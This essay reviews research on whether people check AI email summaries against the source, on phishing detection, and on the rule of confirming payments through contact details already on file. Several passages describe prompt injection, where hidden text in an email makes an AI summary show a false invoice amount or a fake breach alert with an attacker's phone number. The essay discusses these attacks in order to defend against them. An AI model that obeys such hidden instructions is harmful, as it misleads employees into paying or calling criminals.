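An aid in a control room gives advice beside the instruments, whereas an AI summary usually appears above a text, and people can read it instead of the text. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this position. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, and recruited 278 people in the United States through an online platform.

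Each participant considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They first saw the product description from Amazon. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales. The researchers had reworded real Amazon summaries to make a favourable and an unfavourable version for each product, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

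The summaries moved people's attitudes in the expected direction, by an average of about 0.9 points when they came before the reviews and about 0.4 when they came after, according to the researchers' model. Unfavourable summaries had a larger effect than favourable ones. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary.

This last result shows that reading the source is still useful after seeing a summary, because people who had already formed an impression from the summary changed their minds when they read the reviews. When the summary and reviews disagreed, reading the reviews left participants' attitudes unchanged in about 23 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for reading the summary.

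Wang and colleagues showed every participant both the summary and the original text, so their experiment can't be used to measure how many people would have stopped after the summary. They note that Amazon and Google both place the summary above the material it describes, and that a person who is satisfied with it may never reach anything that could correct it. Email assistants often put the summary first too.

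The participants also underestimated the effect of the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16 per cent of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27 to 28 per cent. A person can find a text unhelpful and still know that it influenced them, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about staff surveys, because employees who report that they don't rely on AI summaries may be wrong.

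A shopper who reads a good summary and bad reviews of a dog leash can settle on a middling opinion, but an employee who notices that a summary and an email give different invoice amounts knows that one of them is wrong. The order in which people read the summary and the source probably matters less for figures they deliberately compare than for impressions, such as how serious an incident sounds. An analyst who first reads that an incident is "minor" may interpret the whole log in that light.

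### How often do users open the sources?

In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 30 social scientists and students to look for publications and data in an academic search engine, once with an AI summary of the top five results and once without. Each search lasted up to ten minutes. Participants opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it.

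The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real effect or produced this gap by chance. The task also encouraged participants to open sources, since they had to find documents. An employee who wants to know what an email says has less reason to open it after reading a summary.

A smaller finding may be more relevant to omission errors. The search engine showed only the first four lines of each summary, about half of it. On average, users clicked to see the rest less than once per search, so some people don't read the whole summary. If the line asking customers to phone before paying into a new account comes at the end, an employee could miss it even though both the email and the summary contain it.

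Other research has had mixed results. Schott and colleagues cite studies in which people who used chatbots or AI search tools visited significantly fewer primary sources and often didn't verify the answers. They also cite an eye-tracking study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. The summaries attracted attention but didn't change how often people clicked on results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis in which Google users were less likely to click on links when a summary appeared. On balance, these studies suggest that people visit fewer sources when they use AI answers or summaries, but none of them concerns email or security, where the source is already in the reader's own mailbox.

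### Tasks that feel too simple to check

People also decide which answers are worth checking. In *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 14 people who had used Microsoft 365 Copilot, including designers, software engineers and researchers, answered questions about a fictitious company with about 1,000 employees and 10,000 emails, files, messages and calendar entries. Each person first used an ordinary chat assistant, then a prototype that added a map of the documents behind each answer.

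Participants were less likely to check an answer when the question felt simple. Lee and colleagues describe this feeling as subjective, inconsistent, and often mistaken. They don't report how many participants skipped a check or how often.

In one task, participants had to find out who a certain employee was, but the company had several people with that name, and the assistant merged them into one person. Ten of the 14 participants spotted the mistake when they looked at the underlying files in the prototype. The answer itself had given them little reason to suspect an error.

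Many security decisions feel simple. "What are the supplier's new bank details?" is a short question with a short answer, and the answer doesn't show how much depends on it. If employees check only the answers to long or difficult questions, they will tend to miss the details that a fraudster wants to change.

Some participants also tested the plain chat assistant by repeating or rewording a question to see whether the answers agreed. They spent considerable time on this, and it was generally ineffective. Repeating a question never checks the answer against the source, though it may feel like verification. In Gibney's test, all ten summaries of the manipulated email gave the same false amount, so asking again would only have made an employee more confident in it.

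With the prototype, participants typically skimmed the answer and compared it with the documents behind it. This suggests people check more when the sources are visible, but the comparison is not a fair test because everyone used the prototype second, after a short tutorial, and with a researcher present.

### Analysts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Its analysts make security decisions all day and already use language models to explain commands and summarise incidents. They are trained to doubt what they see, so they might be expected to check automated output more than other employees do.

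Studies of these analysts have measured related things, but none appears to have measured how often they compare a model's output with the raw records before acting on it.

The largest field study followed 45 analysts at one organisation for ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, these analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. Help with understanding commands made up 31 per cent of the tasks and writing or editing text 22 per cent, and 41 per cent of the interactions were one-off. An analyst who asked only one question may have accepted the answer or checked it against the log, and the chat history would look the same either way.

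The survey also describes a randomised trial in which Microsoft tested its Security Copilot on 149 novices. Those with the assistant worked 25.9 per cent faster and were 7 per cent more accurate, and the gain on summarising incidents was 46.2 per cent. The survey cautions that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial was neither blinded nor peer-reviewed. Even if the results are reliable, they are averages and don't show what the novices did when Copilot was wrong. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid did better overall but much worse on the events it failed to report.

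*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts produced with the model took less effort and were more readable and consistent. These findings give analysts good reason to check automatic summaries, but they don't show how often analysts do so.

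For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, researchers worked as analysts inside a centre, built an assistant and watched their colleagues use it. This method is well suited to noticing when people skip a check, but less suited to estimating how often people do so elsewhere. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on a qualitative study of 25 practitioners in different roles, who were centrally concerned about over-reliance on language models. Their concern deserves weight because they know the work, but analysts may misjudge how often they check, as the shoppers in Wang's experiment misjudged what had influenced them.

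The missing measurement should be feasible because security tools commonly record which logs an analyst opened and when she closed an alert. A centre could use these records to count the alerts its analysts closed after seeing only a summary. It would still need to plant a few errors to learn whether analysts who opened the log had understood it.

### Do results from students apply to employees?

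The experiments with gauges and capsules provide the clearest numbers, but the participants were students in a simulation. Some differences between their situation and that of an employee reading email would make the students check more often, and others would make them check less.

The students in Skitka's and Manzey's studies lost nothing if they were wrong. Skitka's received course credit, and Manzey's received 70 euros for completing the study. An employee about to send a supplier 48,000 pounds has a better reason to check, so people probably check payments more when the stakes are higher, as long as they realise that the detail in front of them matters.

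High stakes may have the opposite effect with alerts. In the power-plant scenario, students were more inclined to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown when ignoring a real fault could have released radioactivity. A warning about a stolen password similarly makes waiting seem dangerous, so an employee may call the number in the summary.

**Workload.** Skitka's students had to steer constantly, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not they had responded. Manzey's students had to record a carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention. An accounts employee can usually take a minute to open an email, so on an ordinary day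 they should check more often than people did in the laboratory.

The advantage may disappear when she has dozens of payments to approve before the end of the month, and analysts may never have it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* describes analysts who spend so much time verifying false alarms by hand that they risk overlooking real threats. The crowded screen of a flight simulator may resemble their working conditions quite closely.

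People probably check much less when errors are rare, because each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. The aid in Skitka's study was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, and the aid in Manzey's first experiment failed once in 19 diagnoses. But an employee might read hundreds of adequate summaries before one contains a false payment detail.

The second capsule experiment supports this only in part. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. But whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. One session with 20 correct diagnoses is a poor test of what a year of good summaries would do, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months or years in real workplaces.

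An employee's habits also depend on how many errors she notices, which may be far fewer than occur. When Schott and colleagues compared ten GPT-4o mini summaries with the search results they described, they judged only five to be fully correct. Most of the others were partly correct, with faults such as an unsupported detail or a missing result. If office summaries have similar faults, an employee who seldom opens the source will miss most of them and keep believing, from experience, that the summaries are fine.

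Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, so a study's use of student participants is not a strong reason to expect professionals to do much better.

For routine email, the 93.5 per cent that the capsule students achieved is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Skitka's gauges were always in view, and most of the capsule readings were one click away, whereas checking the summary of a long email thread can mean reading the whole thread. Shortly before they began, the capsule students had also been warned to check, and they knew they were taking part in a study. An employee may have had her last training months ago, and usually nobody is watching her.

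## Does reading the original message catch the error?

An employee who opens a supplier's email can catch a false warning in the AI summary, even if the warning came from text that an attacker hid in the email. If the summary includes a warning that someone has broken into her account, but the email she sees is about an invoice and doesn't mention a break-in, she can reject the warning without knowing whether hidden text or a model's mistake caused it.

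### Comparing the summary with the message

Someone who reads only the email may see nothing unusual. In Forcepoint's test with the altered invoice, the visible message gave the true amount, so a reader could find the problem only by comparing the message with the summary. The employee therefore has to check a specific claim in the summary, such as the amount or the alert, against the email.

A wrong amount is the easiest error to find, because the email contains a figure to compare it with. A false alert takes more work, because the person checking must read the whole email, including any older messages in the thread, to be sure it doesn't contain what the alert describes.

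Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing in the summary shows that a line is missing. Besides checking the summary's claims against the email, the employee has to look in the email for anything that would change her decision and isn't in the summary.

An attacker can also leave an instruction in plain view near the end of a long thread. An employee who reads that far will see an odd sentence addressed to an AI assistant. If she only searches the thread for the phone number in the alert, she may find it and think she has confirmed the alert, so she also needs to read the text around the number.

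A reader who relies on a general impression that the two texts match can miss an error. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, so the labels should follow the lowest sentence score. They had five language models score each sentence separately and compared the scores with the human labels. On two of the collections, the labels followed the average score more closely than the lowest score, whichever model did the scoring. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. People seem to have labelled many summaries faithful because most of the sentences were right.

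A reviewer then reread 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, from summaries that people had labelled faithful, and agreed that 61 were unsupported. Some of the faults were harmless, such as website boilerplate in a summary, and labelling news summaries is different from paying an invoice. Still, this habit would let through a summary with one wrong amount among several accurate sentences. The employee should check each important figure separately.

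### The CSIRO experiment

The most relevant measurement of how well people catch such errors comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 adults in the United States to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The articles came from *The Conversation*, a website that publishes research news for the general public. Participants checked five answers for each article, covering where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the main finding was and what the researchers recommended.

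On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked it for plausible but incorrect ones and edited them to match the correct answers in format and detail. For a Scottish study that used camera traps, the wrong answers gave the location as Alberta, Canada, and the technology as drones with thermal cameras.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 54. Only one group could open the full article, scroll through it and search it. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model and read in the instructions that a different AI would check each answer.

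| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy of all judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and participants with the AI explanation took little more than half as long as those with the full article. The explanation looks like the best choice on speed and accuracy alone, but the group that had it accepted far more than 70 per cent of the answers, when only about 70 per cent were right.

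### How many wrong answers did people catch?

Irons and colleagues show accuracy on the wrong answers in a chart and report statistical tests but no percentages in the text. The averages in the table are enough to derive approximate percentages.

Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they rejected. A judgement is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so:

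accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

People accept an answer when they correctly accept a right one or fail to reject a wrong one:

acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes *r*:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*w* − 0.3

*w* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the full article, this gives *w* = (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.81 for the passages and 0.41 for the AI explanation. Putting each *w* back into the accuracy equation gives *r*.

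| Derived from the reported averages | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Each participant saw 15 answers, of which 4.5 were wrong on average. People with the full article caught about 3.3 of these, and people with the AI explanation caught about 1.8.

These figures are approximate because 30 per cent was an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the actual share of wrong answers was 28 or 32 per cent, the detection rates would change by only about two percentage points. They also fit the tests that Irons and colleagues report. On wrong answers, the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, trailing the full-article group by 1.18 standard deviations and the passages group by 1.78. (The text mislabels the passages group in this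 comparison, evidently by mistake.)

The gap is hard to see in overall accuracy because 70 per cent of the answers were right. The explanation group accepted nearly all of those right answers, which offset most of the effect of missing so many wrong ones.

The gap would be even harder to see if errors were rarer, as they probably are in ordinary use. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent, though they had the source document. If 10 per cent of answers were wrong and the derived rates stayed the same, the explanation group would be right 92 per cent of the time and the full-article group 89 per cent. The AI explanation would look like the better check, although people using it would still miss about six in ten errors.

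The passages group caught the most wrong answers, but it also rejected about 16 per cent of the right ones, compared with 9 per cent for the full-article group. Doubting a correct payment amount usually wastes a few minutes, while accepting a wrong one can cost thousands of pounds. A check that makes people somewhat too cautious may therefore be acceptable.

Participants with the AI explanation missed more errors, but their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5, the same as in the passages group and almost the same as in the full-article group. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. However, they didn't trust the explanations more than the others trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers may have concluded that the AI was more accurate, which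 could have made them less critical.

They also draw on earlier research on automation, which distinguishes tools that find information from tools that recommend a decision. The passages group still had to read the evidence and decide for themselves, whereas the explanation group received an argument for a particular judgement.

### Answers that combine several facts

Irons and colleagues also found that the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers, such as the location and the technology. On answers that combined several facts, such as the threats, main finding and recommendations, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis was exploratory, so the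 pattern needs to be tested again.

One of the articles shows why these answers are difficult. The Scottish researchers recommended feeding predators so that they would leave a threatened bird's nests alone. The wrong answer included feeding stations but added limits on hunting permits and a public education campaign, so part of it sounded right. To reject the rest, a reader had to know that the article recommended neither addition. Three paragraphs can't prove that, because the recommendations could be elsewhere in the article.

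Irons and colleagues suggest that participants given the explanation may have accepted the AI's answer because checking it was hard. Participants given the passages leaned toward rejecting answers, perhaps because they couldn't fully confirm them.

A false alert is hard to catch for the same reason as the invented recommendations, because the employee has to establish that the email doesn't contain it. A relevant passage may be enough to check an amount, but she needs the whole message to check an alert. The search is also unlikely to find a condition that the summary omitted, because it looks for paragraphs that resemble the answer.

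Reading the full article took about 20 seconds longer per answer than reading the AI explanation, and participants found it more demanding. That is little extra effort for checking the amount on a 4,800-pound invoice, but it would add up if employees checked every detail of every summary. Lee and colleagues note that such thorough verification undermines the main benefit of having an assistant combine the information. This is a good reason to read the full source only for security decisions.

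### Would employees do as well with email?

The participants knew that their job was to find errors, and the screen showed them which claims to judge, whereas an employee reading her email has to realise for herself that an amount or a warning needs checking. The experiment also did not test omissions, because participants judged only the answers they were shown. For these reasons, 74 per cent is probably too optimistic for ordinary work.

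Other differences favour the employee. She knows her suppliers and has a reason to get the payment right, while the participants were members of the public with no stake in the articles. A supplier's email is also usually shorter than a science article. Irons and colleagues think professionals who check data for a living might be less willing to accept an AI explanation, but they didn't test any.

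The experiment had no attacker either. The researchers planted plausible mistakes in the answers but left the articles alone. A criminal who writes an email, however, controls both its visible and its hidden text. If he expects the employee to compare amounts, he can leave the amount out of the visible message and refer to an attachment. The employee would then find no contradiction and might assume that the assistant had read the figure in the attachment.

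The results are also very weak evidence of whether people would obey a rule to read the source, because the detection rates apply only to people who opened the evidence. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's responses to an article if the person never opened it or, in the other two groups, opened the aid for fewer than four of the five answers. They also excluded articles finished in under 30 seconds, and they replaced any participant who had two or more of their three articles excluded.

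Even these participants missed about a quarter of the wrong answers when they had the full article. The analysis kept anyone who had opened the article at least once, so some may have read little of it. Others may have looked at it without taking in what they saw, like some of the students in Manzey's capsule experiments.

### Recognising a fraudulent message

When a summary accurately conveys what a fraudulent email says, comparing it with the original does not reveal the fraud. Reading the original then helps only if the employee recognises that the email itself is suspicious.

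Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, measured how well people can tell whether an email is legitimate when they can read the whole message. They used ChatGPT to help write emails for a fictitious company, then asked 30 people to sort them into legitimate messages and phishing (email designed to trick the recipient into revealing information or doing what a criminal wants). The analysis covered 146 emails, 69 of them phishing.

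Participants recognised 74.7 per cent of the phishing emails and 88.8 per cent of the legitimate ones. They recognised 72.5 per cent of phishing emails about finance and supplier bills, and 76.0 per cent of phishing account and security notices. These two categories contained only eight and five phishing emails respectively, and accuracy did not differ significantly between topics overall.

The conditions favoured the participants in some ways, because they had just completed a short phishing course and about half the emails they saw were fraudulent. In a normal inbox, fraud is rarer and the employee is usually thinking about something else. But the employee might know that a real supplier never writes in a certain style, which the participants could not know about a fictitious company.

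More warning signs, such as urgent language or an outside sender, made phishing easier to recognise but also made people more likely to reject legitimate emails. People's confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right. It averaged 80.1 out of 100 for correct judgements and 70.3 for incorrect ones.

In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, Di Nocera, Arciulo and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 30 Italian speakers, all aged 40 or under, as they judged 106 emails, including real phishing emails. Participants had up to 30 seconds to decide whether each email was suspicious. On average, they caught 24.33 phishing emails and missed 5.70, a detection rate of about 81 per cent. They also flagged an average of 18.87 legitimate emails, about 27 per cent of those in the analysis.

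That detection rate is higher than in the study by Winokur and colleagues, but the false alarm rate is more than double. The two studies used different emails and participants, so the comparison is rough. Part of the improvement may come from participants being more willing to call an email suspicious.

People spent longer on the phishing emails they missed (15.0 seconds on average) than on those they caught (11.8 seconds). This may be because harder emails take longer to judge and also deceive more people. When participants caught a phishing email, their gaze was spread more widely across the message, which is consistent with checking the sender and links as well as the main text.

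An employee who sees only a summary may have less evidence than the participants in either study, because the summary could easily omit a slightly misspelled sender address or a link that doesn't match the company's name. Reading the original email gives her some chance of noticing a fraud, even though its main purpose is to check whether the summary is faithful.

Someone checking the original email is probably less likely to catch the error if a criminal wrote the email specifically for them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated AI-written emails that drew on people's public social media data as realistic and not very suspicious. Less personal emails tended to seem more suspicious. These ratings don't show how many people would have fallen for the emails.

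Looking for bad grammar is also less useful than it used to be. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, reports that language models can reduce obvious spelling and grammar mistakes. If the criminal also writes from the supplier's real mailbox, the employee may find nothing wrong in the message and will have to ask the supplier whether the request is real.

### Can a second AI do the reading?

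An organisation could save the employee time by using another model to compare the summary with the email. The seemingly discouraging CSIRO result isn't a fair test of this idea, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, although the participants thought it was checking whether the answer was right. Sometimes it produced arguments against a wrong answer anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might do better.

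The result shows that giving people a persuasive explanation without the source is dangerous. Irons and colleagues suggest asking the model to argue both for and against the answer. Earlier research indicates that this may reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly improved people's overall use of AI advice, but there was no sign that they helped people spot bad advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that was not significant.

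Deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion only partly protects people from being misled by it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw a conflicting AI suggestion. They switched to the suggestion in 48 per cent of cases when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. An employee who has read the email correctly could therefore still change her mind if a second assistant confirms the false summary.

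Adding a review by a second model can catch more errors but still miss many. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7 per cent.

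The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who could not verify some records of the same-model reviews. The reviewers also had no source document to compare with the text, so checking an invoice amount against an email should be easier.

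Models seem to make partly different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models that judged whether AI-generated work met a set of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. However, Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A second model can catch some of the first one's errors, but an organisation can't assume that the two make errors independently.

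The two models are even less independent if both read the same manipulated email. None of these studies tested that case, but the altered invoice illustrates the risk. A second model given that email's full text would find the false amount in the hidden part and could wrongly confirm the summary. It might also follow the attacker's instructions. It should therefore receive only the text that the employee can see, prepared separately from the first model's input.

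Even then, a second model can't tell from the email alone whether a supplier has changed its bank account. If the model finds a mismatch, the employee has a good reason to open the email, but she should read it before making a security decision even if the model finds none.

A tool could also help her by pointing to the relevant passage, which is closer to the aid that worked well in the CSIRO experiment. It should highlight the passage in the email as she normally sees it, because copying the passage from the email's code into a separate panel could show her the attacker's hidden text as if it were part of the message.

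## Why confirm through a contact channel already on file?

The sender of an email chooses the contact details in it. When a criminal emails an accounts department in a supplier's name, the reply address, the links and the phone number in the signature can all lead back to the criminal. An employee who calls that number to check whether the email is genuine may therefore be asking the person who faked it.

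Her company recorded the number in its supplier file before the email arrived, perhaps from a signed contract, so the criminal can't redirect it by writing a more convincing message. To answer her call, he would also have to take over the supplier's phone line or get a false number into the file. If he controls only the email, her call reaches the real supplier and exposes the fraud.

A phone number in an AI summary is no more trustworthy than one in an email. The model may have copied or invented it, and in either case the organisation didn't choose it.

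Criminals can also supply the second channel themselves. Computer Weekly's *‘Dual-channel’ attacks are the new face of BEC in 2026* (2026) reports figures from LevelBlue, a company that sells email security. In 2025 LevelBlue counted more than 5,000 attacks in which a criminal began by email and then tried to move the conversation to another channel. That channel was text messaging in 66 per cent of cases and an app such as WhatsApp in 32 per cent. An employee who gets an email and then a text message confirming it may have heard from the same criminal twice. LevelBlue also found that emails urging people to call a malicious number more than doubled during the year. The figures come from its own filtering service, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

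### Business email compromise

The rule about known numbers grew out of a fraud called business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account to get money or data. A January 2015 FBI alert, which the Wisconsin Court System reprinted, gives its former name, the "Man-in-the-E-mail Scam". That name particularly fits the version in which the criminal reads the messages between two businesses and steps in when a payment is due.

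Nacha explains how criminals get into that position. An employee clicks a link, sees what looks like her usual email login page, and types her password, which goes to the criminal. He then logs into her real account and sends emails from it. In one variant, he watches the mailbox of a title company, which handles the paperwork and payments in American house sales. Shortly before a sale closes, he tells the buyer how much to pay and where to send it. The buyer was expecting such a request and has little reason to doubt it.

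The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) ranks this fraud second by losses, behind investment fraud.

| Business email compromise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint (calculated) | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

Complaints rose by about 16 per cent in 2025 and losses by 10 per cent, so the average loss fell slightly. These totals include only what victims reported to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) also draws on other police reports and on filings by financial institutions. It counts 305,033 incidents and 55.5 billion dollars in "exposed" losses worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023. The two counts use different sources, so they should not be added together.

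### What the official advice says

*Business Email Compromise Continues Swindle and Defraud US Businesses* (2015), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the clearest early statement of the rule. It tells businesses to confirm changed payment instructions by phone, using a number "taken from a known contact list for that vendor" rather than from the electronic message. The FBI (2015) also advised people to question changes to wire instructions through "a known avenue", such as a phone number both parties already know.

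Nacha's *Business Email Compromise* (2019) advises against using "reply" to check whether a payment request is genuine. It tells employees to forward the message instead, and either type the correct address or choose it from a known address book. The question then goes to the real person, even if the request came from an imitated address. This doesn't help if a criminal has taken over the real mailbox and can answer the question himself. Nacha also tells staff not to rely on email alone, but to speak to the chief executive in person or by phone.

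Some official advice is looser and does not rule out using the phone number in a fraudulent email. The FBI's 2024 notice recommends "secondary channels" or two-factor authentication for verifying changes to account information. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in its guidance *Phishing attacks: defending your organisation*, advises organisations to verify important email requests through a second type of communication, such as a phone call, a text message or a conversation in person. An organisation that copies either instruction into its own procedure should add that the number must come from its own records.

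A company dealing with a new customer has no number on file. Criminals exploit this by posing as employees of real companies, ordering goods on credit and disappearing. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* advises sellers to call the business's main phone line and ask whether the person who sent the email works there. It also tells them to type the company's web address instead of clicking a link. Calling the main line is weaker than calling a number already on file because the seller has to find the number first, but the email's sender still doesn't choose it.

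### Confirming a security alert

If an employee reads in a summary that someone has broken into her email account, she can ignore the phone number in the warning and open the account from her own bookmark or by typing the address. If the alert is real, she may find it on the account's security page. If she is still unsure, she can call the help desk at the number in the company directory.

Criminals were using false alerts before anyone could plant one in an AI summary. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes callers who pose as a bank's support staff and sometimes warn of fraudulent transactions. They persuade the customer to give them a password or one-time code, then log into the account, reset the password and transfer the money out. The FBI had received more than 5,100 complaints about such takeovers in 2025 when it published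 this warning in November. Its annual report later gave a lower figure for the full year, about 4,700, with losses of $359.7 million.

Impersonation of trusted organisations extends far beyond that one scheme. The FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency, reports that people lost 3.5 billion dollars to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. A false alert in a summary could lead a victim into the same kind of phone call.

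If an analyst investigating an alert about a login from abroad messages the account's owner on chat, an intruder may read the message and reply, posing as the owner, that she is travelling. The owner's mobile number may be no safer if it comes from a profile the intruder could have edited. The analyst needs a number from staff records that nobody can change from inside the suspect account.

### How much does the call reduce the risk?

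A call to a known number fails if staff don't make it or if the attacker can answer it. Let *s* be the probability that staff skip the call, and *c* the probability that the attacker also controls the known channel. If every other call exposes the fraud, then:

probability that the fraud passes = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

Suppose that staff skip one call in ten (*s* = 0.10) and the attacker controls the known number in one case in fifty (*c* = 0.02). These figures are invented, like all the others in this example. The share of attempted frauds that pass is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118, or 11.8 per cent. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 would pass because nobody called and 18 because the attacker answered the call.

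Halving the number of skipped calls lowers the result to 6.9 per cent, while halving the attacker's chance of controlling the number lowers it only to 10.9 per cent. A company in this position should therefore work on getting staff to make the calls before it spends much on protecting the phone numbers. The priority would reverse if staff skipped only 1 per cent of calls and attackers controlled 10 per cent of the numbers.

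The formula can badly understate the risk when the two compromises are linked. The 2 per cent might be a fair estimate for suppliers in general, but the call matters most when a criminal already controls a particular supplier's email. Many office phone systems have an online account, and he might be able to reset its password by email and forward the supplier's calls to himself. The mailbox may also contain a request from the customer for updated contact details, and he can reply with his own number. *c* should therefore be the probability that he controls the phone given that he already controls the email. If that were 20 per cent, 28 per cent of frauds would pass.

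The attacker can influence *s* too. A company's staff might skip 10 per cent of calls over a year, but the attacker can send his request late on the last working day before a holiday and mark it urgent. The probability of a skipped call may then be much higher than the yearly average.

The formula also assumes that a call always works if it reaches the real supplier. In practice an employee may speak to the wrong person or ask a poor question. If *m* is the probability that such a call misses the fraud, the formula becomes:

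probability that the fraud passes = *s* + (1 − *s*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*]

With *m* = 0.10 and the original values of *s* and *c*, 20.6 per cent of frauds would pass.

| Invented assumptions | Frauds that pass |
|---|---|
| Staff skip 10% of calls, attacker controls 2% of numbers | 11.8% |
| Staff skip 5% of calls | 6.9% |
| Attacker controls 1% of numbers | 10.9% |
| Attacker controls 20% of numbers because he already has the mailbox | 28.0% |
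| One in ten calls that reach the supplier misses the fraud | 20.6% |

Each row after the first changes only one assumption. In this example, poor calls do almost as much damage as skipped ones, even though the company's records would show that staff had followed the rule.

### How callbacks fail

A criminal can defeat this check by first getting a false phone number into the file. He writes in the supplier's name to announce a new number and asks for nothing else. An employee updates the file because the change seems harmless. Some weeks later the criminal sends new bank details, and an employee who calls the number on file to confirm them reaches the criminal instead of the supplier.

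The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advises companies to verify changes to contact information as well as to invoices and bank details. An employee should confirm a new number by calling the old one. J.P. Morgan also tells its business customers not to change contact details based on an incoming call.

LevelBlue's figures suggest another way a false number could get into the file. In 2025, 43 per cent of the opening emails it saw in this kind of fraud asked for contact, typically to get the victim's mobile number or personal email address. An employee who exchanges numbers with the criminal may save the criminal's number as the supplier's, and a colleague who finds it later won't be able to tell where it came from.

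A phone number found through a search engine may be fake. Criminals can buy advertisements that imitate a real business's, so that their own site appears prominently in the search results. The FBI's account-takeover warning describes fake bank and payroll sites promoted this way, and a fake site could just as easily display a fake support number. The FBI recommends bookmarks for login pages, and J.P. Morgan tells customers not to use a search engine to find their bank's website. An employee with no number on file can look for one on a signed contract, an old bank statement or the back of a payment card.

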